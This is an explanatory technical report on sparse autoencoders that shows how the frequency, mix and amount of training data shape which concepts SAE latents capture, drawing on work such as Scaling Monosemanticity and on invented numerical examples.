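# How training data composition shapes which concepts sparse autoencoder features capture

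## What a sparse autoencoder does and where data enters it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers then try to interpret each direction as a concept, such as Arabic script, the Golden Gate Bridge or a request for help with fraud. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's computation in terms of its internal parts. It interests AI safety researchers because some of the concepts relate to harm. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported finding directions in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet for deception, security vulnerabilities in code and dangerous content.

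The concepts people find in an SAE depend on the model, the text the SAE is trained on, and the examples used to select and name its features. If an SAE seems to contain twenty concepts related to fraud, the model may distinguish twenty kinds of fraud, or the examples may include a lot of fraud.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 512 entries.

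In some layers, each entry of the activation vector is the output of one neuron. Interpreting such a layer neuron by neuron often fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

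A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a layer holds more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the geometry. A space of n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with n. A model that gives each concept its own direction, spread over many neurons, can therefore hold far more concepts than it has neurons. The concepts interfere with one another, since one active concept looks like faint activity in others, but this interference stays low as long as most concepts are absent from most tokens.

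Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two concepts share a single number. The first concept adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1, so the sign shows which concept is present. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of tokens, that happens on 0.01% of tokens, whereas a model that dropped one concept would be wrong about it on 1%.

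Elhage and colleagues observed the same tradeoff in small trained networks. They gave a network five artificial concepts of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and left out the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five in a pentagon.

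Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, however. If two concepts are represented at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the two neurons' axes, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the concepts' directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues add a case with one neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, in which the model predicts the next token better if the neuron activates on two of the concepts than on one. Methods like SAEs can also recover interpretable directions where there is no superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, so finding such directions is weak evidence for superposition.

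### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE tries to undo the packing. The reason for making it sparse, in the account of *Position* (2025), is that a whole dataset may span a great many concepts while any one sentence contains very few. The SAE therefore has many units, called latents, and training allows only a few of them to be active at a time. Each latent i has a set of encoder weights wᵢ, a bias bᵢ and a direction dᵢ of length 1. For an activation x, the encoder computes a value for every latent:

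fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions, each multiplied by its latent's value, plus a fixed vector c:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ]

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second term is the sparsity penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used essentially this loss in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, as did Bricken and colleagues. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latent values on each token, which sets L0 directly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024)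 scaled them up at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

In an invented example, a layer has two dimensions and represents three concepts whose directions lie 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). The SAE has one latent for each concept, with encoder weights equal to that concept's direction. Every encoder bias is −0.1, the vector c is zero, and λ is 0.1.

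Suppose a token contains only A, at strength 2, so its activation is (2, 0). Multiplying by the three sets of weights gives 2, −1 and −1. Adding the bias and applying ReLU gives 1.9, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) = (1.9, 0), which misses the target by 0.1. The squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.1 × 1.9 = 0.19, so the loss is 0.20. The table shows this token and three others.

| Concepts present | Activation | Latent values (A, B, C) | Rebuilt vector | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
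|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 2 | (2, 0) | 1.9, 0, 0 | (1.9, 0) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| A at 2 and B at 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | 1.4, 0, 0 | (1.4, 0) | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| C at 2 | (−1, −1.73) | 0, 0, 1.9 | (−0.95, −1.65) | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| C at 2, but the SAE has no latent for C | (−1, −1.73) | 0, 0, none | (0, 0) | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

When A and B occur together, interference cancels the signal for B, so B's latent stays at zero even though B is present. Shi and colleagues, who use the same three directions, note that the problem is worse when all three concepts are equally strong, because the activation is then the zero vector and no decoder can distinguish it from the activation when no concept is present.

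### Width, dead latents and the average over data

The number of latents in an SAE is its dictionary width. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives typical widths of 16,384 to 262,144, but some SAEs are far wider. Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

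Many of the latents in a wide SAE can be dead, meaning that they never or almost never activate. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens. They found that 2% of the latents were dead in their smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues used the same measure and found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. They cut the share to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

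Whether a latent counts as "dead" depends on the sample of text used to check it. A latent for something that occurs once in a hundred million tokens would probably look dead in a sample of ten million. Activation thresholds also determine which latents researchers examine later. *DLM-Scope* (2026), for example, discarded latents with fewer than an estimated 15 activations in 5 million tokens before naming the rest.

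The loss is an average over the text that researchers feed through the model to train the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) makes this explicit by defining the training vectors as draws from a probability distribution. Data outside that distribution adds nothing to the loss. In the invented example, a latent for C lowers the loss from 4.00 to 0.20 on every token that contains C at strength 2, and leaves it unchanged on tokens without C. If a share p of the tokens contains C, the latent lowers the average loss by 3.80 × p. When p = 0, the reduction is zero, so training does not push any latent towards C, however clearly the model represents it. A latent for a rare concept lowers the average loss only slightly, and rare concepts compete with more common ones for a limited number of latents, so even very wide SAEs miss some rare concepts.

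A direction can appear in the training activations even when the data lacks a whole type of document. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text alone, yet the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also activated on pictures of the bridge. Presumably the model represents the word and the image along a shared direction, so text was enough to find it. They also caution that a combination of other latents may still reconstruct a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

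### How a latent gets its name

Training produces directions and values but doesn't label them with concepts. This report calls a latent a feature only once someone has attached a concept to it, although many papers call any latent a feature. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) distinguishes two ways to attach concepts to latents. Bottom-up methods start with a latent and infer its meaning from the text that activates it most. Top-down methods start with a concept, such as fraud, and search for latents whose activity is associated with it, so they can find only concepts that someone thought to look for.

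For the bottom-up route, Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the 20 inputs with the strongest activation. People cannot read such lists for millions of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced an open pipeline that uses language models instead. Cunningham and colleagues adopted the usual two-step procedure from earlier work on neurons. A language model reads text on which the latent activates and writes a description. It then uses that description to predict the latent's values on other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Among the first five latents of one SAE, the description "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored below zero.

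Kim and colleagues object that this procedure is circular, because language models both write and grade the names, and there is no list of correct answers. A low score can mean that the description missed a shared word ending or topic, or that the latent has no coherent pattern, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases. High scores can also be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

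Reading only the examples that activate a latent most strongly also makes it look more specific than it is. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that activates on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 81% of all tokens on which the latent was active, 98% of those on which it was strongly active, and only 25% of those on which it was barely active.

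### Four bodies of data

Text enters the procedure at four points. Model data is the text used to train the model under study. Dictionary data is the text whose activations are used to train the SAE. Labelling data is the set of examples that people or language models use to select and name latents. Test data is the set of examples used to check a claim about a feature. One collection often serves several of these purposes. For instance, Templeton and colleagues took their top examples from the dictionary data and used it again for the roughly 1,000 activations on which they tested each of four names.

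Model data limits which concepts an SAE can find. In the five-concept experiment of Elhage and colleagues, three concepts were missing from the activations when the training inputs were dense, so no SAE could have recovered them. A researcher who finds no latent for a concept may therefore blame the SAE when the model never represented the concept. This mistake is hard to rule out when model data and dictionary data are similar. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's training text, and could not say whether the model data or the dictionary data explained the concepts they failed to find.

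Correlations between concepts in the dictionary data can distort the directions an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this in toy models whose true directions were known. When one concept tended to occur with four others, the SAE mixed a portion of it into the latents for those four. When the concept tended not to occur with them, the portion was negative, and when there was no correlation, the mixing disappeared. The paper attributes this mixing to a wrongly set L0. By the same mechanism, dictionary data in which fraud nearly always appears alongside banking could produce a "fraud" latent that partly represents banking. Bricken and colleagues raise the broader concern that latents could reflect structure in the text that has no bearing on what the model does. They addressed this concern for the Arabic-script latent by showing that removing it made the model worse at predicting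 Arabic script.

Errors from labelling data give a direction the wrong name but don't change the direction itself. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. In questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they opened with a date and recounted an event, and in novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Across four text collections, the team found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions seemed about as meaningful as neurons. Both annotators noticed a a shared pattern in 82% of the top-ten lists for random directions, 80% of those for neurons and 14% of lists of sentences drawn at random. The study did not test SAE latents, but they are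 named by the same procedure.

A bad name for a latent can pass a test if the test data lacks cases where the name fails. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored well because the scoring method gave most weight to whether a description fit the examples that activated the latent, and too little to whether it also fit examples that didn't. Test sentences with "stop" in other phrases would have revealed the error. Another check is to write new text based on the name and see whether the latent activates. *SAEExplainer* (2026) applied this check to two names from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of latents, and both failed. A latent listed under web development instructions responded to code in one programming language, Dart, and one listed under third-person singular verbs responded to the word "Hates" in film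 titles.

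## Concept frequency and the number of features available

An SAE has a limited number of latents, so representing common concepts can leave none for rare ones. How frequent a concept must be to get a latent depends on how strongly it shows up in the activations, how well other latents already cover it, and how many latents the SAE has.

### A simplified allocation rule

Suppose a concept is present on a fraction p of the tokens in the dictionary data. Whenever it is present, it adds a vector with a fixed direction and length m (the concept's size) to the activation. If the SAE has no latent for the concept, other latents may still reconstruct part of this vector. Let r be the fraction of the squared error that they leave, from 1 if they reconstruct none of the vector to 0 if they reconstruct all of it. Each token with the concept then adds r·m² to the squared error.

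With a latent of its own, at value m, the concept adds no error, but the sparsity penalty charges λm. The latent therefore saves r·m² − λm on every token that contains the concept and nothing elsewhere. Averaged over the data, that comes to about

saving = p(r·m² − λm)

For concept C in the earlier invented example, the formula again gives 3.80 × p. When the SAE has only N latents, loss is lowest if they go to the N concepts with the largest savings. The table applies this rule to five more invented concepts, also with λ = 0.1.

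| Concept | Frequency p | Size m | Error left by other latents r | Saving per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 900 |
| Common, mostly covered by other latents | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.15 | 50 |
| Common but faint | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rare | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Very rare but very large | 1 in 1,000,000 | 40 | 1 | 1,596 |

An SAE with three latents would leave out the rare concept, even though no other latent represents it, and use a latent for a common concept that the others already cover fairly well. The faint concept gets no latent at any width because its reconstruction error is no larger than the penalty for representing it. The same is true of every concept with r·m at or below λ, however common it is.

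Under the rule, concepts of equal size and equal r receive latents in order of frequency. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive this case by setting m and r to 1, which makes the saving p(1 − λ). They assume that each latent responds to a single concept, that different concepts are orthogonal, and that training finds the best allocation. They acknowledge that real SAEs violate the first two assumptions.

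The rule also leaves out some smaller effects. A trained latent takes a value slightly below m, about m − λ/2, because a lower value reduces the penalty. A new latent may also replace others that had been approximating its concept, which removes their share of the penalty. In a TopK SAE, λ is zero, but an active latent takes one of the k places on its token, so the SAE loses whatever the displaced latent would have reconstructed.

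### Coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet

The main evidence that frequency governs which concepts appear as features comes from Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues checked four lists of 100 to 200 concepts each: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single-word names that have few other common meanings and differ widely in frequency.

For each concept, the researchers gave Sonnet a short prompt ending in the concept's name and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activates it. A human rater counted the concept as found if at least one explanation singled it out as the most important part. An explanation about mid-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman failed, while one about mid-century physicists "especially" Feynman just passed. The measure therefore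 depends on the explanations as well as the latents, and the rater can miss a specific latent if its explanation is vague.

The frequency estimates come from searching a stand-in for the dictionary's training data for each name with a space on either side. The search overcounts names with a second meaning, such as the element lead, and misses mentions followed by a comma or full stop.

Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a feature, while those it mentions rarely or not at all had none. Wider SAEs had features for rarer concepts. In each SAE, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive (not dead) latents. The table gives the approximate frequencies, using alive counts calculated from the reported shares of dead latents.

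| Dictionary width | Dead latents | Alive latents | Concept frequency for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | just below 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | just below 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | just below 1 in 12 million tokens |

The widest SAE has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many alive ones, and it captures concepts only about 11 times rarer. Dictionary width alone therefore poorly predicts how rare a concept an SAE can capture.

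Some of the "dead" latents in the widest SAE may be working latents for very rare concepts. A latent with a 1 in 12 million chance of activating on each token, independently of other tokens, has about a 43% chance of not activating at all during the 10-million-token check for dead latents.

Coverage rose gradually as concepts became more common, with no sharp cutoff. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled frequency by the number of alive latents, the results for the three SAEs fell roughly on one S-shaped curve. The allocation rule would produce a gradual rise if concepts of equal frequency differ in size or in how well other latents cover them. The threshold was similar for all four lists, which suggests that these differences are modest among names of elements, cities, animals and foods. They may not be as modest between a city name and an abstract concept such as a request for help with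 fraud, which cannot be counted by searching for a single word.

Even the widest SAE missed some concepts that the model had clearly learned. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" extrapolates that for a concept occurring once in a billion tokens to get its own latent, an SAE would need on the order of a billion alive latents, more than 80 times as many as the paper's widest SAE had. If 65% of latents were dead, as in that SAE, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion latents in total. The estimate assumes that the relationship between concept frequency and the number of alive latents holds far outside the measured range. It doesn't cover concepts represented by a combination of broader latents.

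Templeton and colleagues tentatively use Zipf's law to explain why the threshold is close to one over the number of alive latents. Under this law, the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. The millionth most common concept would then be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth, and an SAE that fills its latents in order of frequency would need ten times as many latents to reach it. If frequencies fall more steeply, the same tenfold increase reaches even rarer concepts, such as ones about 32 times rarer when frequencies are proportional to 1/n^1.5.

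Wider SAEs also need more data. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn it, the amount of training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Training compute scales with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so ten times as many features would take about a hundred times as much compute.

### Adding specialist text

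Adding latents is an expensive way to reach a rare concept, and changing the dictionary data can be much cheaper. If a share w of the tokens comes from specialist text and the rest from web text, the concept's frequency in the mix is

p(mix) = (1 − w) × p(web) + w × p(specialist)

A concept might occur once in 100 million tokens of web text but once in 1,000 tokens of specialist text. If specialist text makes up 1% of the mix, the concept's overall frequency is 0.99 × 0.00000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or almost exactly 1 in 100,000. That is about a thousand times its frequency in web text, and nearly all of it comes from the specialist text. The last column below applies the one-over-frequency pattern from Claude 3 Sonnet.

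| Specialist share of tokens | Frequency of the concept | Alive latents for an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | about 100 million |
| 0.001% | 1 in 50 million | about 50 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 990,000 | about 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | about 100,000 |

The widest of the three Sonnet SAEs would probably lack a latent for the concept if it were trained on web text alone. With 0.1% specialist text in the training data, even the narrowest would have about a 50% chance of learning one. A set of fraud prompts too small to notice in a summary of an SAE's training data could therefore determine whether the SAE has a latent for a particular kind of fraud.

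When specialist text makes up 1% of the training mix, a concept that occurs once in 10,000 tokens of web text and never in the specialist text becomes only 1% less frequent. The mix has a larger effect on general concepts that were barely frequent enough to get a latent. If the specialist text adds 50,000 concepts that each reduce the SAE's loss more than the rarest general concepts do, an SAE with a million useful latents drops 50,000 general concepts. Its features then make the model appear to draw finer distinctions in the specialist field than elsewhere, though the training mix alone may explain the difference.

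The arithmetic holds size and coverage fixed and assumes that the model already represents the concept, so only experiments that change the training data mix can show how closely real SAEs match the arithmetic's predictions.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

The concepts discussed so far have each needed one latent, but a concept may occupy several dimensions. The days of the week, for example, could be arranged in a circle. Michaud and colleagues call such a concept a feature manifold and ask how many latents an SAE will use to represent it.

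An SAE can reconstruct every point on a unit circle with four latents, one for each direction along two axes. However, a point halfway between two axes activates two latents at about 0.71 each, so the sparsity penalty applies to a total of 1.41. A single latent pointing straight at that point would need an activation of only 1. The SAE can therefore keep reducing its loss by placing more latents around the circle, each active on a shorter arc. In toy experiments, Michaud and colleagues found that this continued for dozens of latents before the loss levelled off, although each added latent reduced it only slightly.

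Slightly improving the reconstruction of a very common concept can reduce total loss more than fully reconstructing a rare one. If a circular concept is present on 10% of tokens and one more latent lowers the loss by 0.001 on each of them, that latent reduces total loss by 100 per million tokens. Using the latent for the rare concept in the table of invented examples would reduce it by 9. The SAE therefore reaches a lower loss by subdividing the circle again and leaving the rare concept out.

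To see how far this could go, Michaud and colleagues adapted a mathematical model from research on neural network scaling. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to i^−(1+α), so a larger α means frequencies fall off faster. The loss on each concept shrinks as n^−β when the SAE gives it n latents, so a larger β means the first few latents remove more of the loss. When latents are allocated to minimize total loss, adding one to any concept that already has some would reduce total loss by the same amount. This makes n proportional to p^(1/(1+β)), where p is the concept's frequency.

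The number of concepts with at least one latent grows in proportion to dictionary width if α is smaller than β, but only as width to the power (1+β)/(1+α) if β is smaller than α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, that power is 0.7, so ten times as many latents represent only about five times as many concepts, and the share of latents that represent a new concept keeps shrinking as width grows.

A single common manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In one simulation, the most frequent concept was a manifold, every other concept needed only one latent, and α was 0.5. When β was far below α, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million concepts. The rest of its latents went to the manifold.

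Nobody knows the true values of α and β, so Michaud and colleagues do not claim that real SAEs behave this way. To estimate α, they looked at how often latents activate in two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and the 10,000th most active latent, frequency fell with rank to the power −0.74 in the SAE with 16,000 latents and −0.57 in the one with 32,000. They read this as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their formula is −(1+α), so these slopes would put α between −0.43 and −0.26, which, taken at face value, is the harmless case. Activation frequencies are also an uncertain guide to concept frequencies, because tiling would itself change how often each latent activates.

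The estimate of β depends on the shape of the manifold. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and on some high-dimensional spheres the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents or more. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a concept could vary in strength, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this the more realistic case and the strongest argument against the worry.

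They also looked for tiling in real models. Latents packed closely along a manifold should point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbours. Few latents did in SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour (1 means identical directions). In the SAE they examined more closely, those neighbours all stayed inactive over more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs were not dividing up a manifold. In Inception-v1, an older image-recognition network, a meaningful fraction of latents had very similar neighbours, but these could be duplicates. The check works best for low-dimensional manifolds, since latents spread over a high-dimensional one can stay further apart.

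In the Sonnet SAEs, some extra latents divided existing topics more finely and others covered new ones. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the narrowest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the widest, each covering a more specific part of the topic, a pattern they call feature splitting. They also found a group of earthquake features in the two wider SAEs with no nearby counterpart in the narrowest. Splitting resembles tiling in that a common subject takes up more latents, but the new latents may represent real distinctions, such as the one between Alcatraz and the Presidio. Having eleven features therefore doesn't mean a subject is eleven times as important to the model as a subject with one.

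### Frequency in the model data

The allocation rule concerns how often a concept appears in the SAE's training data. The concept's frequency in the model's own training data matters earlier, because it influences whether the model develops a direction for the concept at all. The Sonnet SAEs were trained on text much like the model's training text, so their coverage results reflect both effects.

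Theoretical work supports a frequency effect in the model itself. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* analyses a model that learns to predict the next token while passing information through a limited number of dimensions, and shows that it preferentially keeps directions that are both common in its data and useful for prediction. In the simplest case, where the directions are at right angles, this preference depends on the product of frequency and usefulness. In synthetic tests, trained transformers and pretrained language models, these directions were also the easiest to read with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

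This law has the same form as the allocation rule, but with usefulness for prediction in place of size. An SAE can assign a latent to a large direction that hardly affects the model's output and miss a small direction that affects it a great deal. The features an SAE finds are therefore a biased sample of what the model uses, even when both are trained on the same data.

Thresholds are more concrete for factual relations. A model represents a relation such as "capital of" linearly if a single linear map takes its representation of France to Paris, its representation of Japan to Tokyo, and so on. Such maps count as forming consistently when edits based on them change the model's answer as intended more than 90% of the time on average. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this happens for relations whose subjects and objects occur together about 1,100 times in the training text.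 The threshold is about 2,000 in OLMo-7B and about 4,400 in the smaller OLMo-1B, both open models with public training data. The link with frequency holds throughout training, so it isn't just a result of the model becoming more capable.

These thresholds come from correlations, and linear maps sometimes form below them. They also concern pairs of words, so they are a poor guide to how many examples of fraud a model needs before it represents fraud. They do show that the number of occurrences matters for the model. A model trained on ten times as much text can reach 2,000 occurrences of a pair that is ten times rarer. Under the allocation rule, more text from the same mix doesn't help an SAE with a fixed number of latents capture rarer concepts, because each concept's share of the text stays the same.

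The model may or may not have learned a concept, and the dictionary data may or may not contain it, which makes four cases.

| | Dictionary data contains the concept | Dictionary data lacks the concept |
|---|---|---|
| **Model has learned it** | A latent forms if its saving is large enough | Training gives no direct reason to form a latent, though related text may supply the direction |
| **Model has not learned it** | No latent can represent it, though one may respond to words that accompany it | No latent, and the SAE alone cannot show which data is responsible |

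If the model has learned the concept but the dictionary's training data lacks it, the obvious remedy is to add text about it. Adding text can also help when the concept appears too rarely in the data for the dictionary to learn a latent for it, which is one explanation for the missing London boroughs. If the model has not learned the concept, the added text can be misleading, because the new latents may respond to the vocabulary of the added documents and someone may then name them after the concept.

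Asking the model is an easy way to start separating these cases. Sonnet listed the boroughs correctly, so the gaps in the SAE were not due to gaps in the model's knowledge. A linear probe tests more directly whether a layer's activations encode the concept, but it requires labelled examples.

### A rare concept with a very large activation

The very large concept in the table of invented examples is hard to reconcile with the claim that SAEs learn concepts in order of frequency. It occurs on 1 token in a million, a thousand times less often than the common concept, but has the highest saving of the five. The saving depends on the square of a concept's size, so when sizes are well above λ, a concept that is k times rarer needs to be only about √k times as large to save as much. A concept that is a thousand times rarer than the common one therefore needs to be about 30 times as large, and the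 very large concept is 40 times as large.

By the rule, an SAE should learn this concept first, but it may not in practice, partly because researchers often rescale activations before training. Templeton and colleagues multiplied all of Sonnet's activations by the same number, which preserves differences in size between tokens. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) instead scaled each token's activation to length 1. A concept that dominates its token then has a size of about 1 instead of 40. If the other sizes in the table stayed the same, its saving would fall from 1,596 to 0.9 per million tokens, below that of the ordinary rare concept.

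The training procedure can also blunt the effect of a rare, very large error. With 2,048 tokens in a batch, a concept that occurs on 1 token in a million appears about once every 490 batches. Chaudhry and colleagues clip gradients, a common precaution against unstable training that limits how far any one batch can move the weights. Clipping therefore weakens the rare batches from which the SAE could learn a concept that produces such an error. If the concept appears only a few times in the whole run, whether it gets a latent may depend on chance, so the token budget affects whether a second run finds it too.

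More generally, training may fail to reach a good allocation even when one exists. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that dead latents result from the geometry of the learned directions as well as from a lack of varied data. If the input to a latent's ReLU is negative on every token, the latent outputs zero and receives no gradient, so it cannot recover even when the data contains a concept it could usefully represent.

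One set of experiments tested how geometry affects SAEs, using artificial data with 1,024 true directions in 256 dimensions. Each input combined 16 directions, so each direction appeared in 1.6% of inputs on average, which is very common for a concept in language. When the directions were independent, every type of SAE worked reasonably well. When they shared a strong common component, over 95% of the latents in a TopK SAE died at typical sparsity levels, even though the number of concepts per input had not changed. The experiments left out the usual techniques for reviving dead latents, so the 95% figure overstates the problem in well-tuned SAEs. Still, the result shows that a dead latent does not prove that the SAE's training data has run out of concepts.

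Their own design reduced the share of dead latents in the same test to about 41%. It lowers the sparsity penalty for latents with high average activity and raises it for those with low average activity. A latent for a rare concept has low average activity unless it activates very strongly when the concept appears. Such a latent would have a higher λ in the allocation rule, so this remedy for dead latents could strengthen the bias toward common concepts.

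## The amount and variety of training data

The allocation rule implies that more text from the same sources should not change which concepts get latents, as long as there is already enough for training to find a good allocation. How much text is enough depends on the goal. An SAE can learn to reconstruct activations well from a small amount of data, but it needs much more to learn the features it would get from a large dataset.

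### From 5 million to 500 million tokens

Researchers commonly train SAEs on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs need that much data. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on a single layer of each of three open language models: Google's Gemma-2-2B, EleutherAI's Pythia-160M and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

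The comparison covered four SAE designs. The ReLU SAE is trained with a sparsity penalty. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a whole batch, so some tokens get more active latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero if its value is below a learned threshold. Matryoshka BatchTopK extends BatchTopK by requiring nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activations on their own.

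The reference SAEs trained on 500 million activations from web text. For the smaller budgets of 5, 25 and 50 million, the researchers kept 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations in each pool drawn from the text stream. The smallest budget therefore contains a few tokens from each of a great many documents across the whole stream. The study varies the amount of data but barely changes the variety of the text, so it can't show how an SAE would do on 5 million tokens from a handful of sources.

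Reconstruction was almost complete with the smallest amount of training data. Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations. A score of 1 means the predictions are as good as with the original activations, and 0 means they are as bad as with the activations set to zero. A Gemma BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents scored 0.979 after training on 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 25 million and 0.987 after 500 million.

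To see whether the smaller SAEs had also learned the same features as the 500-million-token reference, Ghosh and colleagues paired each SAE's latents one-to-one with latents in the reference. They did this twice, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity first for the encoder weights and then for the decoder directions. A latent counted as strictly matched if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7 (an angle of less than about 46 degrees).

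| Model | Design | Strictly matched at 5M tokens | At 25M | At 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The percentages depend heavily on the cutoff. For Qwen's BatchTopK SAE at 50 million tokens, lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the share of matched latents from 18% to 73%. But weakly matched latents can respond to different concepts. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the smaller SAE's latent responded to medical words and its match to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

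Concepts missing from the training data probably explain little of the gap. If the one-over-frequency pattern from Claude 3 Sonnet holds here, the rarest concepts that an SAE with 16,000 latents should capture occur about 300 times in 5 million tokens. The smaller SAEs' training data included these concepts, but the SAEs learned different directions for them or divided them up differently.

Shorter training may be part of the reason. The paper states that each activation is used once and that the number of optimization steps is the same at every budget, which are hard to reconcile. With 2,048 activations per batch, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, whereas one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000. If the 5-million-activation runs stopped after 2,400 steps, the results in the table partly reflect how long the SAEs trained.

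The study also gives no match rate for two SAEs that both trained on 500 million tokens. Without that baseline, it's unclear how far 29% falls below the achievable rate, because SAEs that differ only in their random seed also learn different features. The SAEs it compares may have shared a seed. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random values. One of those two pairs has a similarity below 0.2, so its latents seem to share little besides their initial values.

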